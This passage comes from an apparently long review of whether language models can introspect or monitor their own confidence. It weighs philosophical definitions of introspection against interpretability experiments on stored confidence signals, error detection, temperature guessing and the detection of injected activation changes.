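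This helps researchers decide where to look, but a useful ability may still be missing. In Cacioli's tests, five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, although telling right answers from wrong ones would have been useful. Browning and Veit also warn that an AI system may match people on a test through a very different mechanism. Language models pose a further problem because they have learned how people describe introspection. In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman therefore borrows a method from animal research, using tasks in which a model must act on its internal state instead of describing it.

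### Feedback without a concept of mind

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) describes procedural metacognition, in which a system monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without representing it in concepts, so it needs no idea of what thinking is. Conceptual metacognition, by contrast, draws on beliefs about oneself and the task, such as "I am bad at dates".

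Procedural metacognition relies on cues about how processing is going. When a person tries to remember a name, the cues include how quickly an answer comes and how many alternatives come with it. Over time, the person learns which cues tend to accompany success and so comes to expect a certain pattern. A mismatch between expected and observed feedback then guides the decision to answer or keep trying. According to Proust, an agent has to learn three things: how well it generally does at a type of task, how to adjust that estimate for the case at hand, and how sure it needs to be, given the possible gains and losses.

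The question about João IV illustrates the scheme, with invented numbers. The system consists of a language model and a program that records the model's past answers. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.75.

1. The records show that the model got 80% of past questions about historical dates right. This is above the threshold, so the system attempts the question.
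2. The model writes "He died in 1654", giving the year a token probability of 0.4. In the past, answers with a probability near 0.4 were right 45% of the time. The estimate for this answer is therefore 0.35 below what the system expects for questions of this type.
3. Releasing the answer would have an expected score of 0.45 − 3 × 0.55 = −1.2. The program withholds it and runs a search.
4. The search returns 1656. The program records the error, which slightly lowers both the 80% and the 45% for next time.

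The system never represents a belief, a mind or itself. The token probability is a fact about the model's processing, like the speed of a person's recall, and the program has learned from experience how much to rely on it. This closely matches Proust's scheme, but only when the model and the program are taken together. A deployed model does not normally change its weights between conversations, so here the program does all the learning.

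Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that the psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Peter Carruthers would not call this metacognition, because they hold that metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts such as belief and knowledge. Proust objects that this turns a theory into a matter of definition. She also cites evidence that monitoring one's own thinking and having such thoughts about it can occur separately. In one experiment, children of about three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects and then rated their confidence on a scale of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered correctly, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had been right.

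Proust's account supports only part of the functional view, because she thinks awareness has a role. In her account, cues are compared unconsciously, but the comparison produces conscious feelings, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, and these guide the decision. She argues that an agent has to weigh its uncertainty against rewards, risks and effort, and that feelings let it compare them on a common scale.

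The system in the example uses points as its common currency, and nobody supposes that it feels them, so weighing uncertainty against possible losses does not always require feelings. But the designer chose in advance which losses would count and how much. Proust is trying to explain how animals and people make flexible decisions when nobody has made those choices for them, and a system with a fixed scoring rule does not show that this is possible without feelings. Her work gives good support to the functional view's claim that self-monitoring needs no concept of a mind, but the claim that it needs no awareness requires a separate argument.

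### Whether models could introspect better than people

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, make a bolder claim. They argue that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and could even be better at introspection than people. They reject five objections:

- The training data offers a model no direct route to knowledge of itself.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states keep changing.
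- Reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, distorts what models report about themselves.
- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
- Models imitate language without understanding it.

Cappelen and Dever's positive argument is that models process information and recognise patterns better than people do. Models could therefore develop more sophisticated theories of how minds work, and could become more reliable when applying those theories to themselves. The argument doesn't require models to be aware. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the defence of AI cognition in their later book as neutral on consciousness.

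The argument is strongest if people know their own minds by interpretation, since a better interpreter should then have better self-knowledge. But a theory has to be combined with data about the particular case. A model might have learned that language models often confuse the year a king was crowned with the year he died, and still fail to detect that it has just done so. If its only evidence is its text, anyone with the same theory and the same text could judge it equally well.

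Experiments on earlier models do not show the superiority over human introspection that Cappelen and Dever propose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", but that they usually fail the tests. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. If that trend has continued, later models may be closer to the superiority Cappelen and Dever propose, though improvement over earlier models would not show that they introspect better than people.

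### The objection that the definition is too broad

A definition broad enough to cover animals, machines and aliens may also include things that nobody would call introspection. Stoljar parodies such a definition in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* by defining "bistrospection" as any process by which a system represents local restaurants and can use the information to control its behaviour. A person searching for restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so are aliens who mistake an Indian restaurant for an enemy fuel store. Studying one case would reveal nothing about the other. Stoljar thinks that introspection, as Kammerer and Frankish define it, is just as hopeless as a subject of research.

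Kammerer and Frankish write that a scientist who studies their own mental states with a brain scanner is not introspecting, because current technology would not usually deliver the results in time to guide behaviour. Stoljar finds this baffling in a project about all possible minds. The definition does not rule out a scientist with a faster scanner. Probes already give AI systems the equivalent of one, since a program can pass the probes' scores back to the model as it writes. That arrangement would seem to be introspection on the liberal definition.

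In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova presses the objection with the example of a smart heating system. Thermostats in each room share their readings, an AI assistant adjusts the heating to the owner's sleep, and the system reports the temperatures to the owner's phone. Zakharova argues that this system monitors and regulates itself and communicates its states, but does not introspect. Zakharova also doubts that language models have a lasting self that could introspect.

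An obvious objection is that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova anticipates this and argues that, since a system need not represent its states as mental, the mechanism could be the same whether it monitors temperatures or mental states. That is true, but whether a process is introspection can still depend on what it monitors, just as an autobiography differs from a biography in whose life it describes, even if writing both takes the same skills.

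Her better argument is that if the heating system's readings happened to track a person's mental states, that person could "introspect" by checking the display. Kammerer and Frankish would have difficulty rejecting this case, because they accept a similar one. They imagine a creature that finds out it is angry because an unconscious process monitors its raised voice and gestures and makes it literally see red. To count this as introspection but not checking the display, they would have to explain why the monitor must be inside the system that introspects.

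Comșa and Shanahan cannot make the reply about mental states, because they replaced "mental" with "internal" to avoid implying consciousness. When a boiler sends its correct water temperature to a phone, the report is accurate and has the right cause. Their definition covers only language models, but they give no reason why the boiler's report should differ in kind from a language model's.

Kammerer and Frankish have a more promising reply in their commentary on the definition, where they assume that introspective information is available throughout the system and usually enters into its reasoning. If they made this a requirement, it would exclude sweating and the immune system, two of Zakharova's other examples of self-monitoring without introspection. It would also exclude the many self-assessment loops in which only an outside program reads the signal, but not those in which a model writes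 out its uncertainty estimate and can then act on it. The heating assistant might still pass if it reasons about its readings, so the condition works only together with the requirement that the states be mental.

Proust's work suggests another restriction, which is to count only the monitoring of cognitive activity. She defines this as activity with an informational goal, such as remembering a name correctly. The restriction would exclude ordinary thermostats, which regulate room temperature, but include a loop that estimates whether an answer is right, and the definition would still not mention consciousness. It would also include a heating system that checked its own sensors for faults, but this is acceptable because such a system would be assessing the reliability of its own information.

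This restriction also partly meets Stoljar's demand for a subject that researchers can study. Systems that estimate their own errors share problems such as overconfidence, and researchers can apply the same measures of calibration and discrimination to all of them. But Stoljar could accept all this and call the subject metacognition rather than introspection. Stoljar's definition limits introspection to knowing conscious mental states in a way that differs from the perception and inference people use to understand others. A self-assessment loop without awareness therefore does not count as introspection, however well it works.

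The liberal approach has led to research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how Anthropic's experiments on introspection drew on this philosophical work, including Kammerer and Frankish's. In those experiments, researchers changed a model's hidden states and checked whether its reports changed accordingly. This test is stricter than the broad definition requires, so the experiments do not vindicate that definition.

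Kammerer and Frankish could replace the word "introspection" with "introspection*" without harming their research, but the findings would then mean less to anyone hoping to learn whether models are conscious. Researchers treat people's introspective reports as evidence about experience, and another version of *Missing the Subject* objects that it is unclear what "lightweight" introspection would reveal about a model's consciousness or even its cognitive abilities. The objection is right about consciousness, because meeting a definition that doesn't require awareness gives no reason to think a system is aware. A causal link between state and report is still worth establishing. If a model's stated doubt depends on a state that tends to accompany errors, a user can treat the doubt as a warning, whether or not the model feels it.

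## The view that models evaluate their answers by a separate process, as people do

A model's stated doubt can serve as a warning only if something inside the model tends to produce it when an answer is wrong. One candidate is the token probabilities that selected the answer. Some researchers think another source is a second evaluation, which happens after the answer is complete and can contradict it. They take the idea from research on human decisions. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe how people often know they have made a mistake before anyone points it out. A second evaluation would explain how they know.

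### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model a person who has to say whether a pattern on a screen is moving left or right. The model has four variables:

- $d$ is the true direction, −1 for left and 1 for right.
- $X_{\text{act}}$ is the evidence behind the choice. It is a noisy impression of the direction, and the person chooses right when it is above 0.
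- $a$ is the choice, also −1 or 1.
- $X_{\text{conf}}$ is the evidence that the person uses to judge the choice.

Confidence, $z$, is the probability that the choice matches the true direction:

$$z = P(a = d \mid X, a, m, \vartheta)$$

Here $X$ stands for the person's evidence, $m$ for the way they compute confidence, and $\vartheta$ for settings such as how noisy the evidence is.

In first-order confidence, $X_{\text{conf}}$ equals $X_{\text{act}}$. Suppose the pattern is moving left, but noise gives the person an impression of +0.05, so they wrongly choose right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this impression makes right 52% likely, so their confidence is 0.52. Any impression that made left more likely would also have made them choose left. With two options, first-order confidence therefore never falls below 0.5.

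In second-order confidence, the two kinds of evidence overlap but differ. The person has to judge a decision without direct access to the evidence behind it, which Fleming and Daw show is the same calculation as judging somebody else's decision. It multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}) \times P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

The first is how likely a direction is, given the evidence used for judging. The second is how likely the person was to make this choice if that direction was the true one.

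Suppose that $X_{\text{conf}}$ is −1 for the person who chose right, that both kinds of evidence have a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Based on $X_{\text{conf}}$ alone, the probability that the pattern is moving right is 12%. But the choice is evidence too, because with this $X_{\text{conf}}$ the person would choose right 40% of the time if the pattern were moving right and 11% of the time if it were moving left. Combining the two gives a confidence of 0.34, which is below 0.5, so the person concludes that they have made a mistake.

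The second evaluation helps only if it is partly independent of the first. If the two kinds of evidence are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, they always agree, so the person cannot detect errors.

Noticing an error does not prove that confidence is second-order in this sense. People can also notice errors in a simpler "postdecisional" model that Fleming and Daw describe, in which more evidence arrives after the choice and the person adds it to what they already had. The choice itself does not affect confidence in this model, because the person still has all the evidence that led to it. In the second-order model the choice does affect confidence, so people should separate their right answers from their wrong ones better if they choose before rating their confidence. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in a published experiment with anagrams. *Action information contributes to metacognitive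 decision-making* reports two more experiments in which people judged their decisions better when they had information about their own response.

### An example with three answers

The same reasoning applies to a language model that always picks its most probable answer. Suppose a model is asked when King João IV died, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1640, 0.3 to 1656 and 0.2 to 1654. It answers 1640. A program that reads the model's confidence from the same probabilities gets 0.5, the highest of the three.

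With three options, first-order confidence can fall below 0.5. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the program could calculate that 1640 was more likely wrong than right, and abstain. But it could not detect an error, which Fleming and Daw define as concluding that another answer was better, because 1640 would still have the highest probability.

Now suppose that a second evaluation compares the finished answer with the question and detects that João became king in 1640. Suppose also that this evidence is four times as likely if he died in 1656 or 1654 as if he died in 1640. Multiplying 0.5 by a quarter and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.2 for 1640, 0.48 for 1656 and 0.32 for 1654. The model now has grounds to withdraw 1640 and answer 1656.

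Real models complicate the first half of this argument because they choose one token at a time. A model may pick a first token with a probability of 0.6 over one with 0.4, when the best continuation of the chosen token has a probability of only 0.5. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.3. If the rejected token had a continuation with a probability of 0.9, that answer would have a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most probable token at each step therefore does not guarantee the most probable answer, and the model never computes the probability of the answer it passed over.

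### Where stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for a second evaluation inside language models. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and repeated parts of the work with the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and with Magistral Small 24B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

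Gemma answered TriviaQA questions in a few words. It then received a new prompt containing the question, its own answer and a line break, with instructions to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating.

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how Gemma rates its confidence. It might compute its confidence when it reaches the final colon, by going back to the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer earlier, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The line break right after the answer can distinguish between the two. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state there cannot depend on the later request. If changing that state raises or lowers the rating in a predictable way, Gemma must have stored something about its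 confidence there.

Steering changed Gemma's confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated very highly and for 25 that it had rated very low, and used the difference between the averages as a vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21–25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the network selects the answer's first word.

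Kumaran and colleagues used patching to test whether the line break carries enough information to produce a rating. They first replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, which reduced confidence to the lowest level. They then copied the original hidden state back at one token and one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

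**Noising** tested whether the rating depends on that information. Replacing the state at the line break with an average changed some ratings, again mostly at layer 25. Doing the same at the final colon changed ratings from about layer 30 onward.

Swapping the line break's state between answers gave the best evidence that this state carries information about confidence, not just the answer's content. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Both effects peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar confidence.

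**Attention blocking** traced the route between the tokens. Each token collects information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can cut individual connections. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the route had three steps:

1. At layers 22–28, the line break collects information from the answer. Cutting this connection changed about 20% of the ratings.
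2. At layers 30–36, the final colon collects information from the line break. Cutting this connection changed up to about 21%.
3. At the last layer, layer 61, the network turns the state at the colon into a rating.

Cutting the colon off from the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. This counts against the idea that Gemma computes confidence on request. In the longer prompt with ten levels, cutting the connection from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information instead reached the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between. Preventing all later tokens from attending to the line break still changed about 20% of the ratings.

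These tests are good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone asks for a rating. But most of the effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the main route, not the only one. They also say that the evaluation happens while the model is answering, which goes a little beyond the evidence. A network has the same hidden states whether it writes a text or reads it, but only if everything earlier in the text is the same too. Here the prompt that produced the answers differed from the one in which they made their changes, so the tests strictly show what happens when Gemma reads an answer it gave earlier.

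### Whether stored confidence adds to token probability

If stated confidence were first-order, token probabilities should largely explain it. Kumaran and colleagues tested six summaries of the token log-probabilities in each answer, including the average, the lowest, and the values for the first and last tokens. These explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the layer-40 hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call the signal stored there a "richer evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question.

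Gemma's stated confidence varies in ways that token probabilities do not capture, but this does not make it more accurate. Average log-probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The extra 38% is variation in stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Noticing and correcting errors

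A second evaluation should help a model notice its mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and stated its confidence. In another prompt, the researchers showed it the answer and asked whether it was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". In a final prompt, they repeated this verdict and asked for the correct answer.

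Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma picked the most probable token every time, so the gain cannot come from random sampling. But it may come partly from the change in format, because the first prompt forbade reasoning and the final answers were often long and contained some. Asking for a long second answer without a verdict would show how much of the gain depends on the self-check.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors. Its rejections were still informative, since over 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with about 25% of all its answers. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had approved.

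To find out what these verdicts depend on, Kumaran and colleagues looked only at the wrong answers. Token log-probability predicted which of them Gemma would approve no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. Another analysis in the same paper gives 0.530 and 0.703, which supports the same conclusion. Since every answer in this group was wrong, these scores measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not the truth. They are good evidence against a purely first-order account, because the signal that selected the answers does not explain which errors Gemma catches.

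A probe at the token after the answer predicted the verdicts on wrong answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.958 at layer 30. It used only the hidden state from before Gemma was asked for a verdict. Gemma's later "Y" or "N" therefore seems to be largely a readout of an evaluation it had already made.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which revisions would succeed. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence barely predicted which ones, scoring 0.524, while the probe scored 0.614. The probe did better than chance, but it is too weak for a system that has to decide which answers are worth revising. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.679.

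Patching again showed that the token after the answer, a line break, affects behaviour. Replacing the answer with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break at layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability. Yet removing the information at the line break alone did not reduce it. At layer 27, removing the information from both the line break and the last token of the answer reduced the ability more than removing it from the answer token alone, so the two tokens probably carry the same signal. The line break is still a convenient place to read the evaluation because it is not part of the answer.

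### Whether the second signal tracks the truth

The verdicts show that Gemma has a signal beyond its token probabilities. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that this signal is more closely tied to whether a model will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right. Kumaran asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating. Each model then decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

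For the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token log-probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Hidden states also predicted the decision better than correctness. At the token after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, a probe for the later decision reached 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66.

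This weakens the comparison with people. In Fleming and Daw's model, a second evaluation is useful because it brings more evidence about the world. In these AI systems, the separate part of stated confidence looks more like a tendency to keep some answers and drop others. People have such tendencies too, and often become more confident in an option because they chose it, but this is a bias in their self-evaluation, not the part that detects errors.

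Kumaran's result is weaker for models that reason in writing, because their token probabilities measure the evidence for an answer less well. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of seven comparisons with these models. Stated confidence may therefore contain useful information that token probabilities miss, although it still predicted the model's decision better than it predicted the truth in almost every test.

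The tests inside the network also don't show how widely models use this mechanism. Most used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that gave factual answers of a few tokens, with no opportunity to reason in writing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found the signal at a token after the answer in multiple-choice and mathematics questions. In Magistral, the reasoning model, restoring the state at that token recovered confidence, but replacing it with an average had no effect. The end of the written reasoning carried much the same information, so the model could get it from there. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use a similar signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this. The largest commercial models may evaluate their answers in the same way, but outside researchers cannot check without access to the hidden states.

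### Whether the signal represents the model's own state

Evaluating an answer by a separate process does not necessarily involve evaluating oneself. An editor, for example, uses the same knowledge of history to spot a wrong date in their own writing as in someone else's.

Gemma's evaluation also works on answers it did not write. Kumaran and colleagues gave it wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled each one "The candidate's answer". Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The signal therefore seems to measure how well an answer fits a question, regardless of who wrote it.

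Under the same label, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers. A model's errors are the ones its knowledge makes plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject than another model's errors. This is a simpler explanation than a bias towards its own work, though such a bias is also possible.

None of this rules out second-order confidence, since Fleming and Daw treat judging oneself and judging someone else as the same calculation. But that calculation includes beliefs about whoever made the decision, such as how noisy their evidence is. In the example of the moving pattern, an $X_{\text{conf}}$ of 0 favours neither direction, yet the person is still 69% confident because they know they usually choose correctly. In a later review, Fleming likewise describes people's confidence in their own decisions as drawing on a model of their own cognitive system as well as a model of the world.

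The experiments on Gemma do not show that it has such a model of itself. To test for one, researchers could keep the question and answer fixed and change what Gemma has been told about its own reliability, for example by telling it that it got most earlier questions about Portuguese kings wrong. A signal that measures only how well the answer fits the question should stay the same. They could also test whether choosing an answer changes Gemma's confidence, which the second-order model predicts, unlike the postdecisional model. Kumaran and colleagues cite work in which choosing an answer made language models more confident in it, but this could be a bias in favour of the chosen answer.

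The most suggestive result so far is the probe for successful revisions, because whether Gemma can correct an error depends on Gemma as well as the question. But the probe is weak, and another model might predict Gemma's successes just as well from the questions alone.

Comșa and Shanahan count any accurate report with the right internal cause as introspection, so a correct report of the stored evaluation could qualify. Some philosophers also require meta-representation, a state that represents another of the system's own states. They would want evidence that the stored evaluation is about Gemma as well as about the king of Portugal.

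## The view that these loops are not self-knowledge

Gemma's evaluation also works on answers that another model wrote. Sceptics think this is typical, and that when a model seems to report on itself, it is often judging something an outsider could judge just as well. Their best-known example involves a setting called the sampling temperature.

### A model guessing its own temperature

The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If the network gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the sampling procedure picks that token with probability

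$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three possible years have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely year to 0.66, and a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 0.44, so text written at a high temperature contains more unlikely words. The model does not receive the temperature as input.

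Comșa and Shanahan tested Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked directly for its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Both answers were right, and the temperature helped cause them by shaping the sentences, so they meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. The model was not always right, and they used the examples to clarify a concept rather than to measure an ability.

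Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, varied temperature and writing style independently. They asked two GPT models and two newer Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and either asked for a factual or "crazy" sentence or left the style open. They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, and each time the model judged whether its temperature was high or low. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three of them also answered "high" more often when the creature was fictional.

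Song and colleagues then showed all four models the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, along with the kind of sentence requested. A model was no better at judging the temperature of its own sentences than the other models were. Song and colleagues conclude that models rely on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

However, none of the judgements beat chance, so the outside models matched the models that wrote the sentences only because both did badly. The mix of prompts made success difficult. A model that answers "low" for every factual sentence and "high" for every crazy one is right half the time, because half of the sentences were generated at low temperatures and half at high ones. Only the plain prompts left room to do better, and a model that was right on 70% of those would still average just 57% overall. The experiment is good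 evidence that style can mislead these reports, but weaker evidence about whether a model has an advantage over outsiders when the task is feasible. Song and colleagues also could not retest Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was no longer available. Comșa and Shanahan had picked it because its writing varied more with temperature than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Temperature may be a poor test of introspection, as *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues. The sampling procedure applies it after the network has finished computing, so it is not a state of the network. To detect it, a model would have to compare the sampled tokens with probabilities it never receives. Hidden states from earlier tokens are only a partial substitute, because the model's early layers can reach only the early layers of previous steps, where the probabilities are not yet settled. A model could fail to detect temperature and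 still have access to states that the network does contain, such as a signal of doubt.

### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection. The process must give information about an AI system's internal states, and it must be more reliable than any method a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

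They illustrate the problem with a sleeping person whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is accurate and has the right cause, but anyone in the room could have made it. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that hunger is different. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by outward signs. Philosophers call this privileged access.

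The limit on an outsider's computation affects which self-assessment loops count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan would count it as introspection if a model reported that seven of its ten sampled answers agree. Song and colleagues would not, because an outsider could draw ten samples and count them too. They would count the same report if the model could tell after a single answer that it would repeat that answer about seven times in ten, and an outsider could be as accurate only by sampling. The report would not have to be perfectly reliable, only more reliable than what the outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation.

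Comșa and Shanahan note that a model could reason about itself in text that the user never sees, much like a person's inner monologue. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the text makes no difference, since an outsider could prompt the model for similar text and judge that text.

A different reply is that people might lack the direct self-knowledge that the hunger example suggests. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people infer their own thoughts much as they infer other people's. If so, requiring direct access would rule out self-knowledge in people as well as models. But Song and colleagues require only an advantage over outsiders, and people can have one even if they infer their own thoughts, because they have evidence that a stranger lacks, such as silent speech and memories of time spent alone.

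The definition is less clear about what the outsider may use. Aoki and colleagues, who build on it, limit the outsider to the model's input and output text. Song and colleagues allow any process that needs little enough computation, and a probe can need very little. These two versions can give different results for the same experiment, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine sentences, added a vector to its hidden states for one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. In the model's best setting, it was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Nobody could have told from the text alone, so the model had privileged access in Aoki and colleagues' sense. But a simple probe on its hidden states was right 99.1% of the time, so the model would fail Song and colleagues'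 definition, unless the 288 labelled examples used to train each probe count as special knowledge or add to its computation.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Lederman and Mahowald, two critics who worked on the temperature experiments, accept that Anthropic has since demonstrated such access by concept injection, which means steering a model with the vector for a known concept and testing whether it can detect the change. They therefore think models can have the access that the temperature reports lacked, at least under artificial conditions.

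### Why privileged access may not be enough

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that introspection requires privileged access but think it also requires second-order computation. This means that the report comes from a meta-representation of the model's own states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They add this requirement because everything a language model does uses its hidden states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as labelling a film review as negative. Second-order computation is more demanding than second-order confidence, which needs only a partly separate evaluation of the answer.

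A model can have privileged access without second-order computation. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of the country they would name next in a list. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models could. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model could succeed by working out the country and reading off its second letter. It would have an advantage over other models, which have no direct access to its answer, but it would not have to represent anything about itself.

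Singh and colleagues explain the difference by analogy with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by subtracting a payment from an account balance. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. It might find that "balance" holds text instead of a number, and stop before subtracting. Language models always use their hidden states in the ordinary way, and Singh and colleagues ask whether the models also represent those states in the reflective way.

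Accurate reports cannot settle this. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state, which is its length as a vector, passes a threshold:

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \cdots + h_n^2} > \text{threshold}$$

Suppose the norm is normally between 90 and 110, and adding a vector raises it to 150. A rule that reports an altered state whenever the norm exceeds 130 would catch every such case without a false alarm. The report would be accurate, the altered state would have caused it, and nobody could have inferred that state from the text. But the rule only connects a large number to a sentence. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that such a rule would have plenty of signal to detect. Even in an untrained network with random weights, their probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, so traces of tampering can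 evidently spread through a network that has never learned to monitor itself.

To tell this rule from a real monitor, researchers would need cases where the norm is high without tampering and cases where tampering leaves the norm unchanged, because the rule gets both wrong. Singh and colleagues ran a related test, in which models often mistook a manipulative prompt for tampering with their hidden states. They would also count it as evidence if a model used the signal as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. They admit that none of this would be conclusive, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

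Many self-assessment loops are built like the tampering rule. A program that starts a search whenever the entropy of the next token exceeds 1 nat also connects a number to an action. It doesn't meet the requirement for second-order computation, no matter how many errors it catches.

Defenders of the functional view can reply that they never claimed to have found this. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers whose experiments they re-examine "define their targets functionally", but object that a phrase such as "introspective awareness" suggests more than a functional result can support. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't count against a functional claim that the experiments support.

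Carruthers' theory is less help against this requirement. It does not require direct inner observation, but a person who infers that they were guessing still represents their own state. Singh and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to inferential self-knowledge, which they consider easier to achieve. A model that concluded from its own conflicting answers that it had been guessing might therefore have the self-knowledge Carruthers describes without being able to inspect its hidden states.

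### Whose states the report describes

Zakharova argues that a language model lacks a subject who could introspect. Introspection takes time, so the subject who has a state must still be there to judge it. She compares a model's self-descriptions to the diary of a fictional character, which can be rich and convincing even though the character doesn't exist. The diary at least has a real author, but she doubts that the model's text has anything similar.

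Zakharova draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that computers in different places may process successive turns of one conversation. The system connects them by adding a transcript to each new input. In Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, a person persists through psychological continuity, such as memories and lasting beliefs, with the right kind of cause. Zakharova argues that rereading a transcript is not enough for such continuity.

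The objection is more serious for some loops than for others. If a program records a model's results over several months, the model's separate runs may well have no common subject. But a check within one answer would need a subject only for as long as the answer takes. Comșa and Shanahan asked for the elephant sentence and the judgement in a single response partly for this reason. Within a response, later steps also draw directly on the hidden states of earlier ones, not only on the words. Another computer could rebuild those states from the text, which makes the connection unlike human memory. This difference may not matter, because Parfit himself thought any cause could be the right kind for what matters in survival.

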